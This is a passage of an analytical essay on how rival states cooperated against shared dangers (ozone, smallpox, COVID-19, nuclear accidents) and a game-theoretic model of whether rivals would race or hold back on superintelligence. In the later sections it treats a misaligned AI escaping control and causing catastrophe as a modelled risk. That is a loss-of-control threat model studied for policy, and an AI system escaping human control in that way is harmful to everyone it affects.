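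Neither government gave up anything it needed against the other. Both had protected their own people by vaccinating them, but they had to keep vaccinating as long as the disease survived elsewhere. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease from returning, while the whole intensified programme cost the world about $300 million. As in the ozone case, the United States would have profited even if it had paid the entire bill. The difference was that no country could eradicate the disease alone, because one remaining outbreak could start the spread again.

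While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was developing it as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that military commanders in the 1970s ordered a permanent stockpile of twenty tons. That figure rests largely on Alibek's word, but the programme's existence is not in doubt, since President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty banning biological weapons.

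The weapon may have caused an outbreak in 1971 in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, where ten people caught smallpox and three died. The first patient had been on a research ship that sailed near an island where the army tested biological weapons. Pyotr Burgasov, another former deputy health minister, said thirty years later that a test on the island had infected her. Some specialists think she may have caught the disease on shore instead. The Soviet government never reported the outbreak to WHO, even though it was helping to supply WHO's smallpox campaign.

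By helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet Union also made the virus more valuable as a weapon. Countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone, so each year more of their people had no protection against an attack. The United States had already ended routine vaccination in 1972.

The smallpox campaign shows that governments can cooperate sincerely against a shared danger while preparing to use it against each other. It does not show that they would cooperate if they knew of such preparations, because the Americans did not know about the weapon. Had they known, they might have stayed in the campaign, but they would have had a strong reason to continue vaccinating their own population. Some distrust remains. The United States and Russia still hold stocks of the virus, and neither has agreed to destroy its own.

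### COVID-19 and the cost of reporting an outbreak

When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the United States and China had been fighting a trade war for more than a year. The virus threatened both countries, and neither stood to gain from its spread. Each needed prompt information from the other, but China's information mattered most because it had the first cases.

Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January 2020. The team did so without official permission, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day. Officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. A year later they refused to give WHO investigators the raw data on the earliest patients.

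Hostility does not fully explain this secrecy. China had also hidden the scale of the SARS epidemic in early 2003, when it was getting on fairly well with Washington. In January 2020 the two governments had just signed a trade deal, and Trump publicly thanked Xi for China's "transparency". Local officials probably feared their superiors more than the Americans. But poor relations in previous years had already done some damage, because the United States had cut the staff of its disease-control agency in Beijing by about two-thirds.

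Hostility did more harm once the virus had spread. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. In July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, which it accused of deferring to China. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had run a secret social media campaign to make Filipinos distrust China's vaccine. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had both supplied vaccine for the smallpox eradication campaign during the Vietnam War.

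Nobody blamed either superpower for smallpox, which was an old disease. COVID-19 was new, and any fact about where it came from could embarrass a government. A country that reported an outbreak early helped other countries but risked travel bans, lawsuits and disgrace.

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It has not yet taken effect, and governments still have to finish an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and who will get the resulting vaccines and medicines. A seventh round of talks ended in July 2026 without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). A ninth round in November also ended without agreement, and members now hope to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

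The quarrel over the annex is mainly about fairness. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries want benefits to be shared on an "equal footing" with pathogens. Indonesia, speaking for another group of countries, said that nobody wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Others argued that drug companies can get genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return.

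China backed the Agreement, but the United States pulled out of the negotiations in January 2025, when Trump ordered a second withdrawal from WHO. So the Agreement is not an example of the two rivals cooperating. The deadlock shows that governments can agree that they share a danger and still fail to agree on how to divide the gains from fighting it, even when most of them are not enemies.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

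The ozone treaties succeeded because cutting CFCs was worth the cost even for a country acting alone, substitutes were becoming cheap, the chemicals had little military value, and countries that stayed out faced penalties. The United States would also have gained more than it spent on the smallpox campaign even if it had funded the whole effort, although eradicating the disease required every country's help. The virus had military value, but the campaign did not restrict the Soviet Union's smallpox weapon. By contrast, a country that shared information about COVID-19 took the blame, while much of the benefit went to other countries.

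AI meets the first condition only in part. A government that makes its own AI systems more reliable protects its own people whatever its rival does, so testing and alignment research can be worth doing alone. A country that halted its most advanced projects alone might buy some time, but it would let its rival take the lead, and a single uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, could still cause the whole catastrophe. By contrast, every tonne of CFCs that the United States did not release meant slightly less skin cancer.

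The most advanced AI also has no substitute yet that does the same work without the danger. A cheap and reliable alignment method would come closest. A company that owned one might lobby for strict rules, as DuPont did, and a foreign government might suspect, as the Europeans did, that the safety argument was a cover for selling a product. Ordinary AI systems could replace the riskiest ones for many commercial purposes, but probably not for a government that wants the most capable system in the world.

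Penalties could help with third countries. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips and could refuse to sell them to any country that rejected an agreement. However, the United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, so the threat would put little additional pressure on China. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions, much as rich countries offered China money to give up CFCs, but the chips would help China build stronger AI. The Montreal trade rules worked by threatening smaller countries with the loss of large markets. They did not bring in the United States, and they probably mattered little to the Soviet Union, which exported few refrigerators to the West.

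AI differs most from CFCs in its military value. The superpowers treated even halons, which only put out fires in their aircraft, more leniently than chemicals that did less damage to the ozone layer. The Soviet Union kept its smallpox weapon throughout the campaign against smallpox, which didn't require participants to give up such weapons. Governments expect far more military advantage from AI than they did from halons. Ozone and smallpox are therefore encouraging precedents for pooling research that helps both sides, but weak ones for limiting what either side may build. The nuclear agreements are a harder test because the danger came from the weapons themselves.

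## Nuclear accidents and accidental war: agreements about a danger the rivals made themselves

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One of them went through most of its arming sequence on the way down, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

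Washington and Moscow could reduce the danger from such accidents with little sacrifice by making the accidents rarer and easier to explain. They could also reduce it by giving up weapons or keeping fewer ready to fire, but that would have weakened them militarily.

### Four agreements, 1963 to 1972

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev finally announced over Moscow radio that he was withdrawing his missiles. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva agreed to connect the two capitals by teleprinter, without either side giving up any weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the agreement a "limited but practical" step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. Washington wanted to reserve the link for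 military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and the two governments used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, dealt with harm that had already begun. The United States had exploded a 15-megaton bomb in 1954 and the Soviet Union a 50-megaton one in October 1961. ADST (2016) attributes the talks to concern about radioactive fallout and the arms race itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that researchers who collected baby teeth had found much more strontium-90, a radioactive substance that builds up in bones and teeth, in children born after large-scale testing began. Fallout poisoned the testing country's own people along with everyone else, so in this respect a nuclear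 test was more like a CFC factory than an attack.

The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. Negotiators had tried for years to ban all tests, but failed mainly because they couldn't agree on inspections. Washington wanted inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, while Khrushchev considered them a cover for spying. Neither side needed inspectors to detect tests in the atmosphere.

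The superpowers gave up little militarily by signing the test ban treaty. Both continued testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. Even so, nineteen American senators voted against it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

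France and China refused to sign the test ban treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, although the fallout was as bad for their own children as for anyone else's. Both countries were still developing their first hydrogen bombs, whereas the superpowers had just finished long series of atmospheric tests. They also resented a treaty that seemed likely to keep them in the second rank. Fear of fallout was not enough to make either government give up tests it believed it needed.

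The agreement on nuclear accidents, which the superpowers signed in Washington on 30 September 1971, grew out of their first talks on limiting strategic weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, early discussions showed that both delegations were worried about accidental war, so they set up a special working group. Each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. Each also had to tell the other at once if a possible nuclear explosion in an unexplained incident, or unidentified objects on its warning systems, could create a risk of war. Each had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Each government chose its own safeguards and neither could inspect the other's, so the most that either gave up was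 the secrecy of some missile tests.

Relations were already improving by then, although American troops were still fighting in Vietnam. Less than two weeks after the signing, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow.

At that summit, on 25 May 1972, the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet ships had been bumping into each other, and each side's aircraft had been making mock attacks on the other's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required crews to avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations, and banned them from simulating attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge or performing aerobatics overhead. Naval attachés would pass on complaints, and officers from both sides would meet every year to review how the rules were working.

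The agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either navy. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft but gave way when the US Navy refused. Both navies could therefore continue to shadow each other, and they gave up only some freedom to harass.

### Agreements made and kept during the hostility of the early 1980s

The early 1980s were a harder test because the détente of the previous decade had collapsed. In May 1983, two months after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan proposed adding a fax machine to the hotline. Talks began in Moscow in August. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. In November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles, and the following May Moscow announced a boycott of the Los Angeles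 Olympics. The hotline negotiators nevertheless met in January, April and July 1984, and finished on 17 July.

The old teleprinters sent 66 words a minute, according to Time's *Foreign Policy*, and could not send pictures. The new fax machines could send maps and drawings, which might help to explain where a stray aircraft or missile was. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* shows that the United States agreed to supply the Soviet Union with fax machines and encryption devices. The Soviet government agreed to buy this American equipment for its most sensitive diplomatic channel ten months after the airliner was lost.

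Time called the 1984 hotline agreement the only substantively new agreement between the superpowers since Reagan had taken office three and a half years earlier. Reagan called it "a modest but positive step" (Reagan Library, 1984). In May 1983 he had also proposed a direct link between the two militaries for exchanging technical information (Reagan Library, 1983), but the agreement covered only the hotline.

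The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Modernizing the hot line* (1984) suggested that both governments wanted to look willing to talk without backing down on anything major. If so, bad relations may have helped bring about the hot line upgrade, because it let each side show the public something while conceding almost nothing. That explanation is less hopeful than fear of accidental war, though both motives may have contributed.

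The annual naval meetings also survived, although the United States considered postponing one in 1980. That April, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the American landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the 1972 rules six times in a week, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. Pentagon officials had already thought of delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser objected that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. The meeting was also the place to complain about the *Harlan County* incidents, so postponing it because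 of Soviet violations would have made little sense.

The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. Its hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings of 1981 to 1983 were plain but cordial. Because of them, the Soviets stopped some kinds of harassment, and the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

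After the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes American officers who found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the 1984 meeting. One of them thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement politically, because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Both navies also had a practical reason to comply, since a captain who harassed a ship one day could expect the same treatment the next.

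Politics could still disrupt this channel. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and Moscow would not apologise or compensate his family. The Pentagon responded by cutting back the social side of that year's naval meeting, and the Soviets then cancelled their visit. It was the first time the two sides had missed their schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. Both governments still called the talks important and said they would look for another date, and the rules remained in force.

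### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear warheads, are a more direct precedent for sharing AI safety techniques. A warhead fitted with one will not arm until someone enters the right code, so neither a thief nor a commander acting without orders can set it off. The early versions were little more than combination locks. Engineers buried later versions deep inside the warhead and made them disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

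The United States developed these locks partly because it did not fully trust its allies. In 1960 members of Congress touring bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on German aircraft, guarded by a lone American soldier. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the devices in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

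The United States shared the principle of the lock but not the designs, which would have revealed how American warheads worked. It is hard to say how much the speech influenced Soviet engineers, who had their own reasons to keep weapons under central control. Still, the American government tried to make its main enemy's weapons safer at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War.

The United States shared less with China. When Chinese officials asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. By then the locks were far more complicated, and explaining one properly meant explaining parts of the warhead around it. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did work together on protecting nuclear materials from theft, until that programme collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese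 spying.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares these decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which covers American dealings with the Soviet Union (1961–1963), China (1990–1999), Pakistan (1998–2003) and Russia (1994–2007). The United States told the Soviet Union about the basic idea of the locks and later worked closely with Russian laboratories on warhead safety and security. It did not give the locks to China or Pakistan, though it gave Pakistan simpler help with guarding its arsenal.

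Ding argues that political will is enough to share simple technology but not complex technology. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. A complex device also requires practical know-how that is hard to write down, so specialists from both countries have to work together, and each side has to trust the other's specialists not to spy. American and Russian scientists built up that trust over years of contact, but American scientists had much weaker ties with Chinese and Pakistani scientists. RAND similarly argues that contact between experts now could make cooperation on AI possible later.

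In the four cases, it is hard to separate the effects of scientific contact from those of politics. American and Russian scientists worked together most closely in the years after the Cold War, when their governments were on unusually good terms and the United States was paying for much of the work. Contact with Chinese laboratories ended for political reasons. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and that nuclear cooperation followed shortly afterwards. So for complex technology, Ding's theory may partly restore the rule that better relations come first, because scientists need time and permission to get to know each other.

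The recipient may be suspicious too. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons. A government that received a rival's alignment software might have the same worry and would be hard to reassure.

### Nuclear winter and the effect of scientific proof

Scientists in the 1980s found that nuclear weapons might also threaten the whole world, no matter who fired them. In December 1983 *Science* published a paper by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan on the smoke from burning cities. Soot would rise high into the atmosphere and block the sun for months. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures could fall to between -15 and -25°C, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. The scientists called this "nuclear winter".

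Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, also found severe cooling, using a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. On 1 November 1983, while the two governments were close to breaking off missile talks, scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the results over a satellite link and broadly agreed.

A country that destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack might still have starved in the resulting nuclear winter. Nuclear winter would harm the attacker even if nobody fired back, so it resembles the danger from an uncontrolled superintelligence more closely than an accidental launch does.

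Reagan and Gorbachev both took notice of the research on nuclear winter. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could "wipe out the earth as we know it", and he recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in summer. But the next month his Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was no reason to change course and made it more important to deter war and develop missile defences. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the Soviet and American models had been "a great stimulus" to act.

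Neither side cut its arsenal at first. The American stockpile stayed at around 23,000 warheads from 1983 to 1986, while the Soviet one grew from about 36,000 to about 40,000 by the usual outside estimates. Reductions began after the treaty on medium-range missiles in December 1987, when relations had already improved greatly. Gorbachev's recollection suggests that the prospect of nuclear winter may have played some part, but he also had a failing economy to save and had seen what radiation could do in the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

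This is only a rough test of what scientific proof can achieve, because the proof was incomplete. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a better model, were predicting much milder cooling, which some people called a "nuclear autumn". Also, both governments already believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so learning that it would be even worse gave them another reason not to fight one, but no obvious reason to disarm.

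A nuclear missile deters the enemy without being fired, so Reagan and Gorbachev could believe in nuclear winter and still keep their arsenals. A superintelligence would be much less useful if its owner never dared to run it, although it might still frighten a rival who did not know that. Convincing evidence that such a system would escape control could therefore affect AI programmes more than the prospect of nuclear winter affected missile arsenals. The evidence would have to be strong, though, because governments might hesitate to act on anything as uncertain as the 1983 climate models of nuclear winter.

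### How much these agreements owed to better relations

| Measure | Relations at the time | Military cost to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Calmer after the Cuban missile crisis | None |
| Test ban, 1963 | Calmer after the Cuban missile crisis | Small, since underground tests continued |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Improving | Notice of some missile tests |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Détente | Less freedom to harass ships |
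| SALT II, 1979 | Worsening | Caps on strategic weapons, though the treaty never came into force |
| Naval meetings, 1980 to 1984 | Hostile | None beyond the 1972 rules |
| Hotline upgrade, 1984 | Hostile | None |
| Medium-range missile treaty, 1987 | Improving fast | A whole class of missiles |

The superpowers agreed on or kept measures that required little sacrifice when relations were bad, but they mostly did not agree to cut their forces until relations improved. SALT II is a partial exception. This pattern is consistent with Rendall and colleagues' hope that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

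A follower of Gray could object that the table overstates how hostile relations were when the agreements were made. The hotline and the test ban came after a partial thaw. On 10 June 1963, ten days before the hotline agreement, Kennedy had made a speech at American University that asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. The accidents agreement came out of arms talks that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed. In March 1968 the United States proposed talks on incidents at sea, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970, and the navies signed the resulting agreement at a summit devoted to détente. That leaves the 1984 hotline upgrade as the only new agreement from a time of high hostility, and it only improved an existing link. Even then, relations had softened slightly, since Reagan had made a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union that January.

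The objection is weakest for 1963. The quarrels over Berlin and Cuba were unresolved, and both sides were still building missiles as fast as before. The main change was that both leaders had been badly frightened. Their fright could have produced both the hotline and the calmer mood, in which case the mood did not cause the hotline. Washington also publicly described its weapon locks before most of the thaw.

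For 1971 and 1972 the objection is much stronger. Collisions at sea were just as dangerous in 1968 as in 1972, and the proposed rules would have burdened the Soviet navy no more in the earlier year. Yet Moscow waited until relations with Washington were improving. The agreement then outlasted the détente that had produced it. Naval officers knew their counterparts, had a scheduled meeting and could point to rules that both governments had signed. The superpowers seem to have found it easier to maintain a safety measure when relations were bad than to start one.

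In June 1985, when relations were only beginning to recover, the superpowers also signed a "common understanding" relating to the 1971 accidents agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. They signed it through a commission they had set up in 1972, which had continued to meet.

American and Chinese officials have been less successful at maintaining such contacts. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing to help protect nuclear materials from theft, which neither government wants. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security. Specialists from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

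## How the risk of misalignment changes two rivals' choice to race or hold back

Hostile superpowers could maintain a hotline and rules for ships because neither lost much if the other cheated. Halting an AI project would be far riskier. Some writers think rivals could still agree to a halt, because a state that cheated would risk catastrophe itself. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can be used to calculate how large that risk would have to be for such an agreement to work.

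### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both talk.

A nuclear arms race can work the same way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives a simple example. A state spends 1 to build nuclear weapons, and if it gets them before its rival, it can take 2 from the rival. If both build, neither can take anything and each has wasted 1. The table shows what one state ends up with.

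| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State does not build | 0 | −2 |
| State builds | 1 | −1 |

The state gains 1 by building in either case. Its rival reasons the same way, so both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. Trust would not help them, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still build to get 1 instead of 0. Only something that changed the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for building, could keep the two from building.

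In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't. The post treats the firing of nuclear weapons as a stag hunt. A state that strikes a peaceful enemy suffers retaliation, for a payoff of −2, so it prefers peace, which is worth 0. But if the enemy is about to attack, the state does better to strike, because it can destroy some of the enemy's missiles and expect −4 instead of −5.

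Peace and war are both stable in this game because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state would hold its fire if it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that its enemy would too.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, two governments could not keep an agreement to hold back unless they could punish cheating, even if they trusted each other completely. If it is a stag hunt, each needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. That confidence does not require goodwill, because a government could loathe its rival and still expect it to hold back, perhaps because it believed the rival also feared misaligned AI.

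### The odds at which holding back pays

People who think nobody can stop the AI race usually picture it as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post quotes, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in the early phase of superintelligence because either side could easily break out of a deal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value a lead over their rivals more than safety. The post's model instead assumes that each state cares only about what happens to itself.

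Two states each decide whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0. If a state builds one first and keeps control of it, that state gains W and its rival loses W. The builder loses control with probability q, in which case both states lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The post assumes that the first system could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the first matters.

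| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| State builds | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

The last entry contains no W because the chances of winning and losing an even race cancel out, leaving only the shared risk.

Suppose that the rival holds back. The state gets 0 if it does likewise, and (1 − q)W − qD if it builds. Holding back is therefore better when qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which is the same as

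q > W / (W + D)

Below this threshold, a state does better by building whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt. If W is 1 and D is 9, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. A state that builds alone can then expect to gain 0.5 at a risk of 5 percent and to lose 1 at a risk of 20 percent.

If the rival builds, the state gains (1 − q)W by building too, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Fear of misalignment therefore gives a state no reason to hold back alone, because the rival will run the risk anyway and the state can influence only who will own the system if it works.

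The threshold depends heavily on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. It is 50 percent if the two are equal in size, and 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as large. The post calls a ratio of nine conservative, since losing control would probably mean extinction. But nobody can measure these quantities, and a reader of the post objected that the benefit of victory could equal or exceed the harm of catastrophe. For example, an ageing ruler might hope that superintelligence would cure ageing. A ruler who valued victory at three times the harm of catastrophe would not hold back until the risk passed 75 percent.

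The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, even though fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. This is because the threshold applies to a state whose rival is certain to hold back, and such a state cannot lose.

The researcher Katja Grace (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". In an earlier article for Time, Grace wrote that some party could always win a classic arms race in theory, but the winner of an AI arms race might be the AI itself.

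### How sure of its rival a state has to be

No government can be certain that its rival will hold back. The post does not calculate how much doubt a state could tolerate, but its payoffs are enough to work this out.

Let p be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that its rival will hold back. Compared with holding back, building brings a benefit of (1 − q)W whatever the rival does. It also brings a cost of qD, but only if the rival holds back, because a rival that builds has already created the danger. Holding back is therefore better when pqD is greater than (1 − q)W, or

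p > (1 − q)W / (qD)

The table again takes W as 1 and D as 9.

| Risk of losing control (q) | Expected result of building alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 12% | −0.2 | 81% |
| 20% | −1 | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | 11% |
| 90% | −8 | 1% |

If the risk of misalignment is 20 percent, a state could think its rival more likely than not to cheat and still do better by holding back. At 50 percent, it would need to believe only that the rival had a one-in-nine chance of keeping its word. Enemies might have that much confidence in each other without any improvement in relations. A large shared danger can therefore help make agreements possible, which Gray's followers expect only political change to do.

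But the risk of misalignment does not remove the need for trust. Just above the threshold, a state needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back, and hostile governments rarely have that much confidence in each other. Mutual building also remains stable at every level of risk below certainty. Even if two governments both believed that a race had an even chance of killing everyone, each would still build if it was sure that the other was building. Both would expect to lose 4.5, when both could have had 0 by holding back.

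If advanced AI were certain to cause a catastrophe no matter which state built it, neither state could gain by building it, whatever it expected its rival to do. The two states would hardly need a treaty.

The fear of losing also matters once a state doubts that its rival will hold back. The post assumes that the loser loses only as much as the winner gains, but a government might consider subjection to its rival as bad as extinction. If the harm from losing rises from 1 to 9 in the example, the threshold stays at 10 percent, but a state needs more confidence that its rival will hold back. The confidence needed rises from 44 to 80 percent when the risk is 20 percent, and from 11 to 38 percent when the risk is 50 percent.

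Political relations still matter here, even though the danger from misalignment doesn't depend on them. Americans would probably fear a British superintelligence less than a Chinese one. Better relations would help by making each side more confident that the other would hold back, and by making it less disastrous to be wrong about that.

Other changes to the model favour restraint. In the post's model, a race between two states carries the same risk of catastrophe as a project by one, although racing states would probably neglect safety. If joining a race raised the risk from 20 to 30 percent, a state that joined would gain 0.8 but add 0.9 in expected harm, so it should hold back even if its rival were certain to build.

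In the comments, the post's author suggests that the loser's AI might also escape and cause a catastrophe. Suppose that either system could do this and that the two would fail independently. With W at 1 and D at 9, holding back would then be the better choice against any rival once the risk passed about 11 percent, so a state would hardly need trust. This result is less encouraging than it looks, because if superintelligence lets the first state to have it win outright, that state could probably shut down its rival's project before completion. If it could not, victory would be worth less than racers suppose.

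### A frightened state that races

*The Manhattan Trap* also uses the stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. They accept racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They also assume that governments put survival first. They then argue that a race would be terrible even for the state winning it.

One of their reasons is loss of control. Another is war, since a rival that expected to lose might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The leading state could avoid an attack only if its rival did not understand what was at stake, could not detect the project, or believed it could still win. If the rival did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. It is unlikely to miss such a large project. And if it believed it could still win, the race would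 be so close that neither state had time to spare for safety.

Their last reason is that winning the race could lead to a coup in the winner's own country. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

In the LessWrong post's terms, war and dictatorship reduce W, the value of winning. If winning were worth nothing, any risk of losing control of AI would make holding back each rival's best response when the other holds back.

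Katzke and Futerman nevertheless give an example of a state that races. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and the American government regards these outcomes as equally bad. The United States goes ahead because it prefers a 10 percent chance of disaster to a 20 percent chance.

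This government values victory only for the safety it brings, and it would gladly stop if China did. It races because it is only 80 percent sure that China will hold back, and it would need to be more than 90 percent sure to stop. By contrast, an ambitious government, of the kind Trachtenberg sees in Beijing and Moscow, puts a high value on W. If that pushes the threshold above the risk it perceives, no assurance about its rival will persuade it to hold back.

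Katzke and Futerman print this payoff table for their trust dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoff table fits its description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column. A lone cooperator then gets 0, a lone defector gets 2, and two defectors get 1 each. By convention, the first number belongs to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, a player facing a defector would get 2 for cooperating and only 1 for defecting. Nobody would have a reason to defect, and there would be no dilemma.

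On that reading of the numbers, a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect", because the confidence required is always less than certainty and falls as the gap between cooperation and racing widens. Their reasoning holds for any stag hunt, but their table starts with a very wide gap. In their example of the United States and China, the checks would have to be very good.

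In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that the winner might not achieve domination, so they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1.

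Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent between racing and holding back, but a state with the slightest doubt should still race, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. These payoffs match the 10 percent risk in the earlier example, where holding back requires complete confidence in the rival's restraint. They caution that only the order of their numbers matters, not the sizes. They also expect cooperation to bring other benefits, such as shared safety research, which would tip the balance towards restraint.

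Their more important argument is that a government can influence its rival's choice. A government that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. The confidence term in the formula above therefore depends partly on the government's own conduct, and a state that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so.

### What happens when somebody is bound to build it

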